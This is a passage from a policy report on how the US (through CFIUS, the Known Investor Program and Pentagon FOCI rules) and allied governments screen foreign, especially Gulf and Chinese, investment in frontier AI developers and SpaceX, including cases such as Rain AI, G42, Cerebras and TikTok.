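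CFIUS looks for unfiled deals in news reports, commercial databases, public tips and classified intelligence. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 says it found thousands of possible cases, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. An investor that decides not to file is therefore unlikely to hear from CFIUS, although a foreign state's stake in a famous AI developer would be easier to notice than most. The law firm Covington has seen a number of inquiries into investors from allied countries as well as from China.

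### Conditions and presidential blocks

CFIUS can clear a risky deal under a mitigation agreement, which binds the parties to certain conditions. For the fund with a board observer at Tamarack, it might require that:

- the observer leave the room when directors discuss unreleased models
- the fund receive no model weights or training methods
- Tamarack keep its networks separate from the fund's
- a security officer approved by the government oversee contact between them
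- the fund ask permission before buying more shares or gaining new rights

CFIUS has used all these general types of conditions, but it doesn't publish the agreements. At the end of 2025, it was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. Its member agencies made 40 site visits that year, down from 79 in 2024. The law firm Paul, Weiss attributes the drop in visits to government shutdowns, while Covington, another law firm, puts more weight on staff losses and limits on travel.

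The best-known recent agreement concerns US Steel. President Biden blocked its sale to Japan's Nippon Steel in January 2025, but President Trump reopened the review and allowed the sale that June. In return, the US government received a "golden share", which has no claim on profits but lets the President veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or transferring jobs abroad. The golden share resembles Anthropic's Class F and Class T shares.

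A golden share in a frontier developer could let the US government stop the developer from moving its headquarters or selling itself to a foreign buyer. But CFIUS could seek one only as part of a deal it had authority to review, and it would have to show that the share addressed a risk the deal created. Nippon Steel had good reason to accept a golden share because it was buying a whole company. A developer selling 3% to a foreign fund would probably look for another investor rather than accept one.

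If conditions are not enough, the President can block the deal or order the investor to sell. He must have credible evidence that the investor might threaten national security, and must find that no other law deals with the risk adequately. Courts cannot review those findings, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that a foreign buyer has the right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Ralls, a Chinese-owned wind farm company, brought that case.

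The Congressional Research Service lists 11 presidential orders since 1990 to block or unwind foreign deals. Nine were against buyers owned or controlled by Chinese interests, and four concerned semiconductor businesses. None involved a frontier AI developer. Two of the orders, against Nippon Steel and against ByteDance's purchase of the app that became TikTok, were never enforced. The total understates how many deals fail, because most parties withdraw before the President has to decide.

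### What CFIUS did in 2025

The 347 "transactions" CFIUS reports for 2025 are filings, and they represent about 274 separate deals. A deal is counted twice if it began as a declaration and later became a notice, and it can be counted more than once if the parties withdrew and refiled. The estimate of 274 excludes the 36 declarations that led to a request for a notice and the 37 notices refiled within the year.

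| Type of filing | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | 140 | 92 cleared, 36 asked to file a notice, 11 left without a decision, 1 withdrawn |
| Notices | 207 | 114 investigated, 61 withdrawn, 15 cleared with mitigation agreements, 2 blocked by the President |

Only 51 of the declarations were mandatory. Parties withdrew 61 notices, then refiled 51 and abandoned the deals behind the other ten. They abandoned three of those deals for commercial reasons, and seven because CFIUS could not find adequate conditions or the parties rejected the ones it proposed. CFIUS appears to have cleared nearly all of the 129 notices that were not withdrawn, blocked or subject to an agreement.

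Sources disagree about how often CFIUS imposes conditions because they count different things. The annual report's figure, 12% of notices, includes temporary measures and conditions on abandoned deals. Covington's 8% matches the 17 notices that ended in a formal agreement. On either measure, most foreign investors who file a notice are cleared without conditions.

| Investor's home | Notices | Declarations | Filings about critical technology companies |
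|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 23 | 18 | 20 |
| China, with Hong Kong | 33 | 5 | 8 |
| Germany | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| United Arab Emirates | 18 | 6 | 8 |
| Canada | 15 | 9 | 8 |
| France | 10 | 14 | 16 |
| Singapore | 10 | 13 | 7 |

Chinese investors filed the most notices, but when CFIUS counted each deal only once, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada led. The law firm Paul, Weiss infers that Chinese investors had to withdraw and refile unusually often, which suggests their reviews were longer and more difficult. The annual report does not give outcomes by country, so outsiders cannot check whether CFIUS also rejected Chinese investors' deals more often.

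### What secrecy hides about AI cases

CFIUS must keep the information that companies give it confidential, and with few exceptions it cannot even confirm that they filed. The companies themselves may disclose a review, but a private developer has little reason to do so. If a sovereign fund buys shares in OpenAI and neither party mentions CFIUS, the public cannot tell whether CFIUS cleared the deal, cleared it with conditions, never received a filing or had no jurisdiction over it.

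The filing statistics give only a rough idea of how many cases involve frontier AI developers, because they sort companies by industry codes that have no category for AI. A frontier developer would most likely appear under software publishing, computer systems design or scientific research. Those categories account for 74 of the 347 filings, and most of the companies in them don't work on frontier models.

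CFIUS's country figures show that Qatari investors filed no notices and just one declaration in 2025, when Qatar's QIA was a "significant" investor in Anthropic's September round. If QIA filed for that investment during the year, it probably used a declaration, unless CFIUS recorded the buyer under another country. QIA may also not have needed to file, because its shares brought no special rights.

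Presidential orders are public, and none has blocked a foreign investment in a frontier developer. It is unknown whether CFIUS has discouraged one, because the seven deals that failed on security grounds in 2025 are unnamed, and an investor could also have dropped its plans after an informal conversation, before filing. Congress gets a classified version of the annual report, which also assesses whether foreign countries or companies have a coordinated strategy to buy American critical technology firms. The public version says only that officials could not provide a meaningful unclassified summary of that assessment.

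## Does the United States treat Gulf, allied and Chinese investors differently?

The United States treats these three groups of investors differently. Four close allies have exemptions in the CFIUS rules, while Chinese investors face heavy scrutiny in sensitive businesses unless their stake is passive. Gulf investors fall in between, and officials judge them largely by their ties to China. By late 2023 CFIUS had reportedly made a Saudi fund sell its shares in a small AI chip company. But in January 2026 Abu Dhabi's MGX acquired 15% of TikTok's American business and a seat on its board. In the meantime G42 had dropped Chinese suppliers, and Sheikh Tahnoon's companies had done business with President Trump's family. It is not publicly known how much either influenced American decisions.

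### Exemptions for four allies

CFIUS has a short list of "excepted foreign states". Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom joined it in February 2020 and New Zealand in January 2022, according to US Treasury's *CFIUS Excepted Foreign States*. According to US Treasury's *How did Treasury determine the eligible foreign states under the regulations?*, CFIUS chose the first three because they share intelligence with the United States and have closely connected defence industries.

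Qualifying investors from excepted foreign states are exempt from mandatory filings and from the review of some non-controlling stakes, according to FindKnowDo's *CFIUS Determines the UK and New Zealand Will Remain "Excepted Foreign States"*. CFIUS can still review a purchase that gives them control. The investor's owners and directors must also come mostly from excepted states or the United States, so a Gulf fund could not qualify just by opening a London office.

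Two of Anthropic's shareholders, Canada's Brookfield and Scotland's Baillie Gifford, are based in excepted states. Most of the largest foreign investors in frontier developers, including Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's GIC and the Gulf funds, are based elsewhere and have to follow the ordinary rules.

### The America First Investment Policy

On February 21, 2025, President Trump sent his cabinet a memorandum, the White House's *America First Investment Policy* (2025). For everyone else, it would ease restrictions in sensitive sectors in proportion to an investor's "verifiable distance and independence" from the investment practices of China and other adversaries (Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and the Maduro government in Venezuela).

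Trump offered allies and partners a "fast-track" review on condition that they avoid partnering with those countries. He did not name the allies and partners, but he said some had "tremendous sovereign wealth funds", which suggests he had the Gulf in mind. He also accused China of investing through partner companies and funds in third countries. On that view, an Emirati fund could bring welcome capital but might also be investing Chinese money.

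Trump told officials to use every legal means to restrict purchases by investors tied to China in technology, energy, healthcare and other strategic sectors. But he welcomed passive investments from "all foreign persons", which includes Chinese ones. A Chinese firm could therefore, in principle, buy non-voting shares in Tamarack if it received no technical information. But Dechert warns that Chinese-linked investments in strategic sectors may sometimes be commercially unworkable. The White House has proposed a US-China "Board of Investment" to discuss such issues, but it remains undefined and would not change CFIUS's powers.

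The memorandum did not change the law either, and its effects so far look modest. CFIUS cleared 66% of short-form declarations in 2025, down from 78% in 2024, and more often asked for a full notice. Covington infers that the policy did not greatly change when CFIUS decides to look more closely, although government shutdowns also strained the process that year.

Conditions on approved deals seem to have changed more. The Justice Department, which usually leads on deals involving Americans' personal data, imposed conditions in 14% of its cases in fiscal year 2025, less than half its average over the previous five years. Covington attributes this partly to more lenient treatment of investors without close ties to China. Those investors may therefore be getting easier terms, though not faster decisions.

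In a strategy published in August 2026, the White House suggested that CFIUS could ease restrictions on investors from countries that screen their own investments in adversaries. A Gulf government would then have another way to show distance from China, by limiting what its funds buy there, and those funds could face fewer restrictions in the United States.

### The Known Investor Program

The Treasury announced the promised fast track, the Known Investor Program, in May 2025 and began a pilot with frequent filers from several countries, whose names are confidential. Investors answer a long questionnaire in advance, so CFIUS already knows who owns and runs them when they propose a deal.

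On February 6, 2026, the Treasury asked for public comments and published 15 proposed eligibility criteria, all of which an investor would have to meet. Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) lists them. Among other things, an investor must:

- have filed at least three separate deals with CFIUS in the past three years, and expect to file another within 12 months
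- have no headquarters in an adversary country, and no directors or officers who are based there or are its nationals
- be no more than 10% owned by an adversary government or by parties on certain US blacklists
- be no more than 25% owned by any one private investor from an adversary country
- have no more than half its employees in adversary countries

These criteria cover who owns and runs the investor but do not limit what it owns. An Abu Dhabi fund with large stakes in Chinese companies could meet all five. Investors report such investments separately in the questionnaire, so CFIUS would have to judge how many are acceptable.

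The filing requirement favours Abu Dhabi over its neighbours. Investors from the United Arab Emirates filed 61 notices with CFIUS between 2023 and 2025, almost as many as Japanese investors, who filed 62. Saudi investors filed ten and Qatari investors five. Declarations also count towards the requirement, but Qatar's QIA may not file often enough to qualify, even though it owns stakes in Anthropic and xAI.

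Qualifying for the program may not help much. CFIUS says the program will not change the committee's jurisdiction or the legal process. The think tank CSIS points out in *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* that the committee would still need to examine the American company in each deal. A trusted investor buying into a frontier developer could expect a full review, because the developer's technology and data would be sensitive regardless of the buyer. Covington calls the pilot's results "mixed", with a lot of paperwork and no visible gain in speed or predictability.

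In September 2026, Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official who oversees CFIUS, said the fast-track program was still in its pilot phase and should start early in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*).

### Rain AI

In 2022 Prosperity7, the venture fund of Saudi Arabia's Aramco, was a lead investor in a $25 million round for Rain AI. Rain was a Californian start-up that designed brain-inspired AI chips, and OpenAI's Sam Altman was an early backer. CFIUS later told Prosperity7 to undo the investment, according to people cited in Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023). The fund sold its shares to Grep VC, a Silicon Valley firm.

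Altman, Rain, Prosperity7 and Grep VC did not reply to Bloomberg's questions, and CFIUS would not discuss the case. Bloomberg linked the sale to American worries about Gulf investors' ties to China, noting that Aramco had invested billions of dollars in China's energy sector. Prosperity7's 2024 investment in the Chinese developer Zhipu lends some support to those worries, although losing its stake in Rain may also have encouraged the fund to invest elsewhere.

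Rain never became a serious rival to Nvidia. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup Following Failed Acquisition* that OpenAI bought Rain's patents after a planned acquisition failed.

### Microsoft and G42

In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in Abu Dhabi's G42. This was American money going abroad, so it was not an ordinary case for CFIUS. The US government had influence over the deal mainly because G42 needed American chips.

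Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, negotiated with G42 in secret and, according to Phenomenal World, persuaded it to sell its holdings in Chinese technology firms and remove Huawei chips from its data centres. CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025) reported that G42 also had to sign a national security agreement with the US government. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about how they would protect the technology.

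G42 separated itself from China more thoroughly than the rest of Sheikh Tahnoon's businesses did. Its shares in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm under the sheikh. Phenomenal World adds that the UAE still works with China on 5G networks, drones and military technology.

### Cerebras

G42 also invested in Cerebras, a Californian AI chipmaker. It bought about 1% of the company for $40 million in 2021 and later agreed to buy another 22.9 million shares for $335 million, according to EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras*. G42 was far more important as a customer, providing 87% of Cerebras' revenue in the first half of 2024.

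The companies voluntarily notified CFIUS of the $335 million purchase. They then made the shares non-voting and withdrew the notice, arguing that CFIUS had no authority over such shares, according to NBC Miami's *AI chipmaker Cerebras announces CFIUS clearance, a key step toward IPO*. But CP24 reported in late March 2025 that the review was still delaying Cerebras' stock market listing.

On March 31, 2025, Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). Its chief executive thanked President Trump and the UAE's leaders. The clearance is weak evidence of leniency by the new administration, because Cerebras had already removed voting rights from the deal.

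The listing took another year. By December 2025, Cerebras no longer named G42 as an investor, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025). It is unclear whether G42 left under American pressure. Cerebras went public in May 2026, and its shares rose almost 70% on the first day, according to Fortune's *Cerebras soars almost 70% by market close in a true blockbuster IPO* (2026). Cerebras' *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* still lists G42 as a significant customer. G42 could probably put more pressure on Cerebras by cancelling orders than it could have with non-voting shares, but investment screening does not cover ordinary sales.

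### TikTok

A 2024 law required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business or face a ban. President Trump approved a plan for the business in September 2025, and the deal closed on January 22, 2026. The software company Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and MGX each took 15% of a new joint venture. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the legal limit of 20%, and other investors hold the rest. Oracle looks after American users' data, and the venture licenses TikTok's recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it.

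MGX also received one of the venture's seven board seats, which would normally allow CFIUS to review even a small stake in a company with so much personal data. The US government accepted a state-backed Emirati investor as part of its solution to Chinese ownership.

The government's decisions on Rain AI and TikTok may still be consistent. It seems to have feared that Rain's chip technology would leak to China through a Saudi shareholder. China's ByteDance already had TikTok's technology, and MGX's purchase reduced ByteDance's stake. But MGX was an odd choice if the government wanted to distance TikTok from China. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX, and Lunate, another of his companies, had taken over G42's ByteDance shares. Unless Lunate had sold them, his companies had an interest on both sides of the deal.

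### Does Gulf money tie the region to American technology?

Supporters of closer ties argue that Gulf states will build AI systems with or without American technology, so the United States should make sure they use it. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, warned in 2025 that refusing to supply these states with chips would push them towards Huawei.

G42 is the best evidence for this view, because American pressure changed what the Gulf company bought and owned. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that G42 could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware. Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman who had asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42's Chinese connections, later said he was glad that it had reduced its Chinese investments.

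However, G42 changed in order to get American chips and Microsoft's investment. It is much less clear that buying shares in American companies has the same effect. A fund that owns part of Anthropic can still finance Chinese developers, and its government can still buy Chinese equipment. Phenomenal World reports that Saudi Arabia's Aramco uses models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in its data centres, and that a Saudi state company has a $2 billion venture with China's Lenovo to make servers.

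Critics fear that technology will leak to China through these connections. There is no publicly known case of a Gulf shareholder passing a frontier developer's technology to China, but this is only mildly reassuring because CFIUS cases and intelligence reports are secret. A stronger reason not to worry about the shares is that a fund with 2% of Anthropic and no access to its technology has little to pass on. Gulf companies that run data centres full of American chips have more to leak, as does a fund with a director at TikTok.

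### Business with the Trump family

Some critics suspect that Abu Dhabi's better treatment was a political or private favour. They point to Sheikh Tahnoon's stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump and Witkoff families' cryptocurrency firm. His representatives agreed to buy the stake four days before Trump's inauguration, but the purchase became public only when the Wall Street Journal reported it on January 31, 2026.

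World Liberty denied that the purchase had anything to do with chips and said neither Trump nor his envoy Steve Witkoff was involved. Trump told reporters he did not know about the investment and that his sons handled the business. The White House said he had no conflict of interest because his children manage his assets in a trust. A person familiar with Sheikh Tahnoon's side told the Journal that the sheikh's team had studied the investment for months and never discussed it with Trump.

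The timing fits the critics' suspicion of a favour. The agreement with World Liberty came five weeks before the America First Investment Policy, four months before the UAE's chip agreement and a year before the TikTok deal closed. But the policy applies to every allied and partner country, and Saudi Arabia, which has no known stake in World Liberty, also received chips. Washington had begun to accept G42 under President Biden, who had no business with the sheikh. Ties to China and American commercial interests could explain most of the decisions even if there was no favour.

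The TikTok deal is harder to explain this way. Officials have said little about why MGX was a better choice than one more American investor, and President Trump personally approved the deal. But this is not evidence that anyone traded one deal for the other.

Better evidence would be a case in which career officials advised against a Gulf investment and political appointees overruled them. Covington has noticed that senior officials at some agencies are now more willing to challenge their staff's recommendations on CFIUS cases, but in its examples this slowed deals that had seemed close to approval. The recommendations are confidential, so the public would probably learn of a case like the first only from a leak, a lawsuit or a congressional investigation.

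## Can anyone find out who the foreign owners really are?

The foreign owners can usually be identified only in part. A frontier developer knows the names on its share register, but one of those names may be a fund with hundreds of investors behind it. The best public evidence concerns SpaceX, the owner of xAI. It came out only because a middleman and another investor sued each other and journalists got the court records unsealed. A stock market listing reveals the very largest shareholders but makes small ones harder to trace.

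### The Tomales Bay list

Iqbaljit Kahlon runs Tomales Bay Capital, an American firm that bought SpaceX shares while the company was private, put them into funds and charged investors a fee to invest in those funds. His investor list became public in June 2026, after the Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the news organisation ProPublica. Elliott and Kaplan (2026), in *Before SpaceX IPO, investors in China secretly acquired stakes*, found that the list included at least a dozen investors with addresses in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia. Each invested between $800,000 and $40 million from 2018 to 2021. At SpaceX's 2019 valuation of $33.3 billion, $40 million bought about 0.12% of the company.

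An address is weak evidence of who someone is. Tomales Bay's lawyer said that most, if not all, of the people on the list were not citizens of China, Russia or any other adversary, and that some only received mail in those countries. ProPublica thought the people it identified were wealthy businesspeople or their children, so the list doesn't show that the Chinese state owned part of SpaceX.

David Su co-founded MPCi, a Beijing venture capital firm, and a company he owned put $15 million into a SpaceX fund in 2020. MPCi has backed Chinese competitors of SpaceX, including two satellite companies that the United States later sanctioned for allegedly helping Russia's Wagner Group. MPCi said Su is a Singaporean citizen living in Singapore and has received no confidential information about SpaceX. ProPublica found no evidence that he had done anything improper.

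The list covers only one middleman, so it cannot show how much Chinese money SpaceX took in total. In testimony that ProPublica reported in October 2025, Kahlon said some Chinese investors were "directly on the cap table", meaning they were on SpaceX's own list of shareholders. He did not say who they were or how much they owned.

It is also unclear what any of these investors learned. In 2021 Kahlon offered a Shanghai company quarterly updates on SpaceX's business, visits and interviews with its chief financial officer. The company sent him $50 million, but SpaceX had the deal cancelled after the plan became public. Tomales Bay's lawyer says its investors received only the funds' accounts, including quarterly valuations. That could be true despite Kahlon's offer, because the Shanghai company never became an investor, but Kahlon evidently thought he could offer access to SpaceX along with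 the shares.

SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, testified that the company had no formal policy on money from adversary countries. He said he asked fund managers to avoid Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean owners because they could make government contracts harder to win. According to other testimony in the case, SpaceX accepted Chinese investors if their money came through the Cayman Islands or a similar offshore centre. This practice would have done more to hide Chinese owners than to keep them out.

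### Where the trail breaks

Su owned a company that invested in a Tomales Bay fund, which held SpaceX shares. Many ownership chains are longer, and someone different has to check each link.

| Link | Who can see it | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial owner | Banks and the agents who set up companies | A relative or associate holds the investment instead |
| Special-purpose vehicle | Its agent and local authorities | Another vehicle owns it, in a place where the public cannot look up owners |
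| Investment fund | The fund's manager | The manager earns fees from each investor and may know only the vehicle's name |
| Share register | The developer | It names the fund but not the fund's investors |
| Government filing | The agency that receives it | The developer can report only what it knows, and small stakes may need no filing |

The Tomales Bay list gives a much closer view than a share register, but it still has gaps of this kind. HAL9001 Partners Fund I, a Delaware company, invested roughly $10 million in 2020. The venture capitalist Roman Sobachevskiy signed its founding papers but did not tell ProPublica whose money it was. The Treasury had fined another company he co-owned for managing a sanctioned Russian oligarch's investment, though it has not accused him personally. A Tomales Bay spokesperson said the oligarch had no part in the SpaceX investment.

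Qatar's holdings are also unclear. Funds linked to Bracket Capital, an investment firm with an office in Qatar, invested about $48 million between 2017 and 2020. Kahlon told SpaceX's finance chief by email that Bracket had money from the Qatari royal family, but the records do not show whether that money went into SpaceX. Another $10 million came from AM FIG Cayman Limited, which gave an address in Doha. None of these investments appear in the usual lists of Gulf investors in xAI and SpaceX.

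American law does little to help outsiders find out who owns a company like HAL9001. Delaware does not collect the names of such companies' owners, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a new requirement to report their beneficial owners to the federal government.

Anthropic also had trouble controlling indirect ownership. A developer can declare unauthorised sales invalid, but it has to find them first. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Stock Crackdown Jolts Buyers in Pre-IPO AI Startups* (2026) reported that the company widened its ban on popular indirect ways of buying its shares in May 2026, and that investors around the world, including on Chinese-language social media, worried that their shares had become worthless. Anthropic named eight firms as unauthorised sellers and then removed four of them from the list, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic named eight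 firms selling its shares illegally*. The head of Hiive, a share-trading platform, said Anthropic had not contacted his firm before issuing the warning.

### What a Pentagon contractor must disclose

SpaceX builds spy satellites, so it also has to satisfy the Pentagon's test for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power, directly or indirectly, to decide how the company is managed in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. This applies even if the foreign interest has never used that power.

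A company that wants clearance for classified contracts fills in a questionnaire, Standard Form 328, and must report important changes later. Among other things, it has to disclose:

- foreign owners of 5% or more of any class of its shares, including indirect owners
- any class of voting shares of which 10% or more is held in names that hide the real owner
- foreign citizens among its directors and senior managers
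- foreign debts
- 5% or more of its revenue from one foreign source, or 30% from foreign sources together

If the answers reveal a problem, the remedy depends on how much power the foreign owner has. If the owner's stake is too small to elect a director, a board resolution shutting it out of classified matters may be enough. If the owner has a board seat but not control, a security control agreement adds Pentagon-approved American directors. A foreign owner that controls the company can keep some say under a special security agreement, but the company may then need extra permission to handle the most sensitive secrets. Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, approved Americans cast the foreign owner's votes. The Pentagon can suspend or withdraw the company's clearance if none of these works.

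A 5% threshold would have missed every known investor on Kahlon's list. At the 2019 valuation, 5% of SpaceX cost about $1.7 billion, more than 40 times the largest of the investments from China, Hong Kong or Russia. The questionnaire is designed to find owners who could influence a contractor, and people with 0.12% or less of SpaceX could not influence it through their shares.

### The senators' letter

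On February 5, 2026, three days after the news that SpaceX would merge with xAI, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a letter with 11 questions (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The senators asked how many SpaceX shares belonged to investors with ties to China or other adversaries, what confidential information those investors could see, and whether the Pentagon had ever reviewed the company for FOCI. They also asked whether the Pentagon had consulted CFIUS, which can open inquiries into deals that nobody filed.

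Senators Warren and Kim called for an immediate review, citing a law that requires the Pentagon to examine whether contractors handle foreign ownership properly. They gave Hegseth until February 20, although a press release from Warren's office, *Warren, Kim Warn That Undisclosed Investments in SpaceX by Chinese Interests* (2026), gave the date as February 18. Neither side appears to have published a reply. House Democrats wrote to Hegseth about the same subject in 2025, and it is unclear whether he acted.

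The letter makes a stronger case that the public lacks information than that anything is wrong. The senators suggested that SpaceX could be operating under foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI), but conceded that nobody outside the company knew what percentage Chinese investors owned or whether they had any influence. These investors seem unlikely to have influence through their shares, because Elon Musk had about 85% of the votes.

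The senators' point about Musk himself may be more serious. His car company, Tesla, builds many of its cars in China and has won tax breaks there, so Beijing could put pressure on him without owning any SpaceX stock. President Trump cited Musk's business in China as the reason for keeping him out of a classified briefing on the country. A complete list of SpaceX's shareholders would not reveal this kind of influence.

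### Keeping Chinese buyers out of the listings

When SpaceX listed in June 2026, the lead banks told the other banks selling its shares to refuse orders from clients in mainland China and Hong Kong, including wealthy individuals. They cited the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American export rules for weapons and related technology. But those rules did not bar Chinese investors from buying the shares, according to a Citigroup note described by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). SpaceX had told the banks not to allocate shares to them.

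Anthropic's offering also excluded institutions from mainland China and Hong Kong. Kommersant's *Anthropic закрыла IPO для инвесторов из Китая* (2026) reported that several banks turned away their orders, again citing ITAR. That reason is harder to understand for Anthropic, which sells software, than for SpaceX, which builds rockets. The banks may have been copying SpaceX's precautions, or Anthropic may have wanted the exclusion anyway, since it does not offer its products in either place. *China investors being shut out as some AI firms go public* (2026) reported, citing three people, that OpenAI was likely to do the same when it listed.

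*SpaceX IPO underscores growing politicization of global tech investment* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, presented SpaceX's listing as a sign that politics was spreading into technology investment. At Anthropic, however, more than half of the roughly 1,200 institutions that placed orders received no shares, and European investors did especially badly, according to CFi.CN's *Anthropic“超级IPO”* (2026). Many Chinese funds would probably have received nothing even if they had not been excluded.

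The exclusion also covered only the initial sale. Once trading began, a Hong Kong fund that the banks had turned away could buy Anthropic shares from existing shareholders through a broker. The company does not learn the buyer's identity from the exchange. China's currency controls make such purchases harder for people on the mainland, but they do not stop a fund that already has dollars abroad. Before SpaceX shares began trading, other investors turned to proxy stocks and bets on the company's supply chain, according to Chen (2026) in *Blocked from SpaceX IPO, Chinese investors get creative to catch a ride*.

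The exclusion therefore cost investors money more than it kept them from owning shares. A fund that bought Anthropic shares at the first day's close paid 17% more than the offering price. The exclusion also spared the companies the embarrassment of selling shares directly to Chinese buyers just before government customers and senators looked at the shareholder list.

### What the 5% rule reveals

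American securities law requires anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares to disclose it publicly. An owner that might seek influence files a detailed form, Schedule 13D, which covers its plans and where its money came from. Passive investors can usually file the shorter Schedule 13G.

For companies this large, 5% is a very high threshold. Anthropic has at most 9.6 billion Class A shares, so an investor could own up to 480 million of them, worth $40 billion at the offering price, without filing either form. GIC and MGX appear to own far less than that. The rule also excludes non-voting shares, which probably include most of Anthropic's Class N shares.

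Even a filing may not name the person who supplied the money. Securities law treats whoever can vote or sell the shares as their "beneficial owner", so a fund manager may file in its own name without naming its clients. In the Tomales Bay case, such a form could have named Kahlon's firm and left out Su.

Large investment managers generally also have to list their American shareholdings every quarter, however small their stake in each company. The reports for the end of 2026 are due in mid-February 2027 and may give the first official figures for some sovereign funds' stakes in Anthropic, but they will not identify the managers' clients either.

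Once a company is listed, its share register is less useful for identifying smaller holders. Most investors in listed companies hold their shares through brokers, so the register shows an intermediary's name. Brokers will tell the company who a customer is unless the customer objects, and a foreign investor who wants to stay hidden presumably would object.

### Do tiny stakes matter?

There is a good case that governments don't need to identify every small, passive investor. Su's $15 million bought about 0.05% of SpaceX at the 2019 valuation, with no control over the shares and, according to both MPCi and Tomales Bay, no confidential information. Tracing every such investor would cost a lot and might drive away harmless money. The CFIUS rules are consistent with this argument, since they usually exempt passive foreign partners in a fund that Americans run.

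Sarah Bauerle Danzman, an Indiana University professor who has reviewed foreign investments for the State Department, told ProPublica that the important question is what investors learn. Details of SpaceX's contracts or suppliers could help Chinese intelligence or a Chinese competitor in which the same investor owns shares. This risk depends little on the size of the stake. The Shanghai company's $50 million would have bought only about 0.05% of SpaceX, which was worth about $100 billion in late 2021, yet Kahlon had offered the investor meetings with SpaceX's finance chief.

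A foreign state can also hide its stake by splitting it among several companies. Suppose eleven offshore companies each own 0.5% of Tamarack's only class of voting shares, and one foreign state secretly controls all eleven. The state's combined 5.5% is enough to require disclosure, but each company's stake looks too small to matter. The law counts investors who act together as one owner, but that rule helps only if someone discovers the connection. No evidence of such a scheme has emerged at SpaceX, and a hidden 5.5% could not outvote the founders at Anthropic or SpaceX.

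The better reason to worry is therefore that foreign investors could learn things that aren't public, mostly from private companies. A listed company generally may not give important news to some shareholders before it tells the public, so a small investor in Anthropic or SpaceX should now learn little that other investors don't. OpenAI is still private and can choose who buys its shares. It could refuse to sell to any fund that won't name its investors, and forbid fund managers to offer those investors meetings with its staff.

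## How do American allies screen investment in their AI companies?

The six American allies compared here review foreign investment under their own laws, and none exempts American investors. All six can block the purchase of a sensitive AI company or attach conditions to it. The foreign buyer is usually American, so officials worry about losing a domestic developer as well as about secrets reaching an adversary. Small stakes mostly escape review, and a developer such as France's Mistral can raise large sums abroad without any investor needing approval.

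### Six national laws and one EU regulation

| Place | Law | Does it name AI? | Stake that triggers a filing | US investors exempt? | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Yes, for three uses | Over 25% | No | Conditions, block, unwind |
| European Union | Regulation 2026/1386, from January 2028 | Yes, general-purpose AI relevant to defence or space | Left to member states | No | Left to member states |
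| France | Monetary and Financial Code | Yes, if meant for sensitive activities | Control; for non-EU investors also 25% of votes, or 10% if listed | No | Conditions, block, unwind |
| Germany | Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance | Yes, for uses such as cyberattacks and surveillance | 20% of votes for those uses | No | Conditions, block, unwind |
| Canada | Investment Canada Act | Only in its guidelines | Control | No | Conditions, block, forced sale |
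| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | No, but it covers much of the software industry | 1% of a listed company, any share of an unlisted one | No, though many passive investors are | Changes, block, forced sale |
| Australia | Foreign Acquisitions and Takeovers Act 1975 | No | Usually 10% of a "national security business" | No | Conditions, block, forced sale |

Some governments can review investments that fall below their filing thresholds. Canada can examine a foreign investment of any size on security grounds. British ministers can "call in" a smaller stake for an in-depth review if it would give the investor material influence over the company. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, cites a case in which ministers imposed conditions on an investor from the United Arab Emirates that was buying 12.8% of Paragraf, a British electronics company.

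Naming AI in a law also has less effect than it seems to. The Australian government's list of critical technologies includes machine learning and language processing, but the list is not part of the country's screening law. A foreign buyer of an Australian AI developer would have to file if the developer made critical technology for the armed forces or intelligence agencies, but might not have to otherwise.

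### Britain's definition of AI

British law requires filings in 17 sensitive sectors. Under *Schedule 3 Artificial intelligence*, a company belongs to the AI sector if it researches AI, or develops products that use it, for one of three purposes:

- identifying or tracking objects, people or events
- advanced robotics
- cyber security

The government first proposed a broader definition, but narrowed it to these three uses after investors complained that they could not tell which deals the proposals covered, as Herbert Smith Freehills' *UK government publishes revised sector definitions for mandatory notification* explains. The narrower definition covers a maker of facial recognition software more clearly than a general-purpose developer. A company that trains a chatbot to write emails and answer questions doesn't obviously fall under any of the three uses, although a model that can find software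 flaws would probably count as cyber security.

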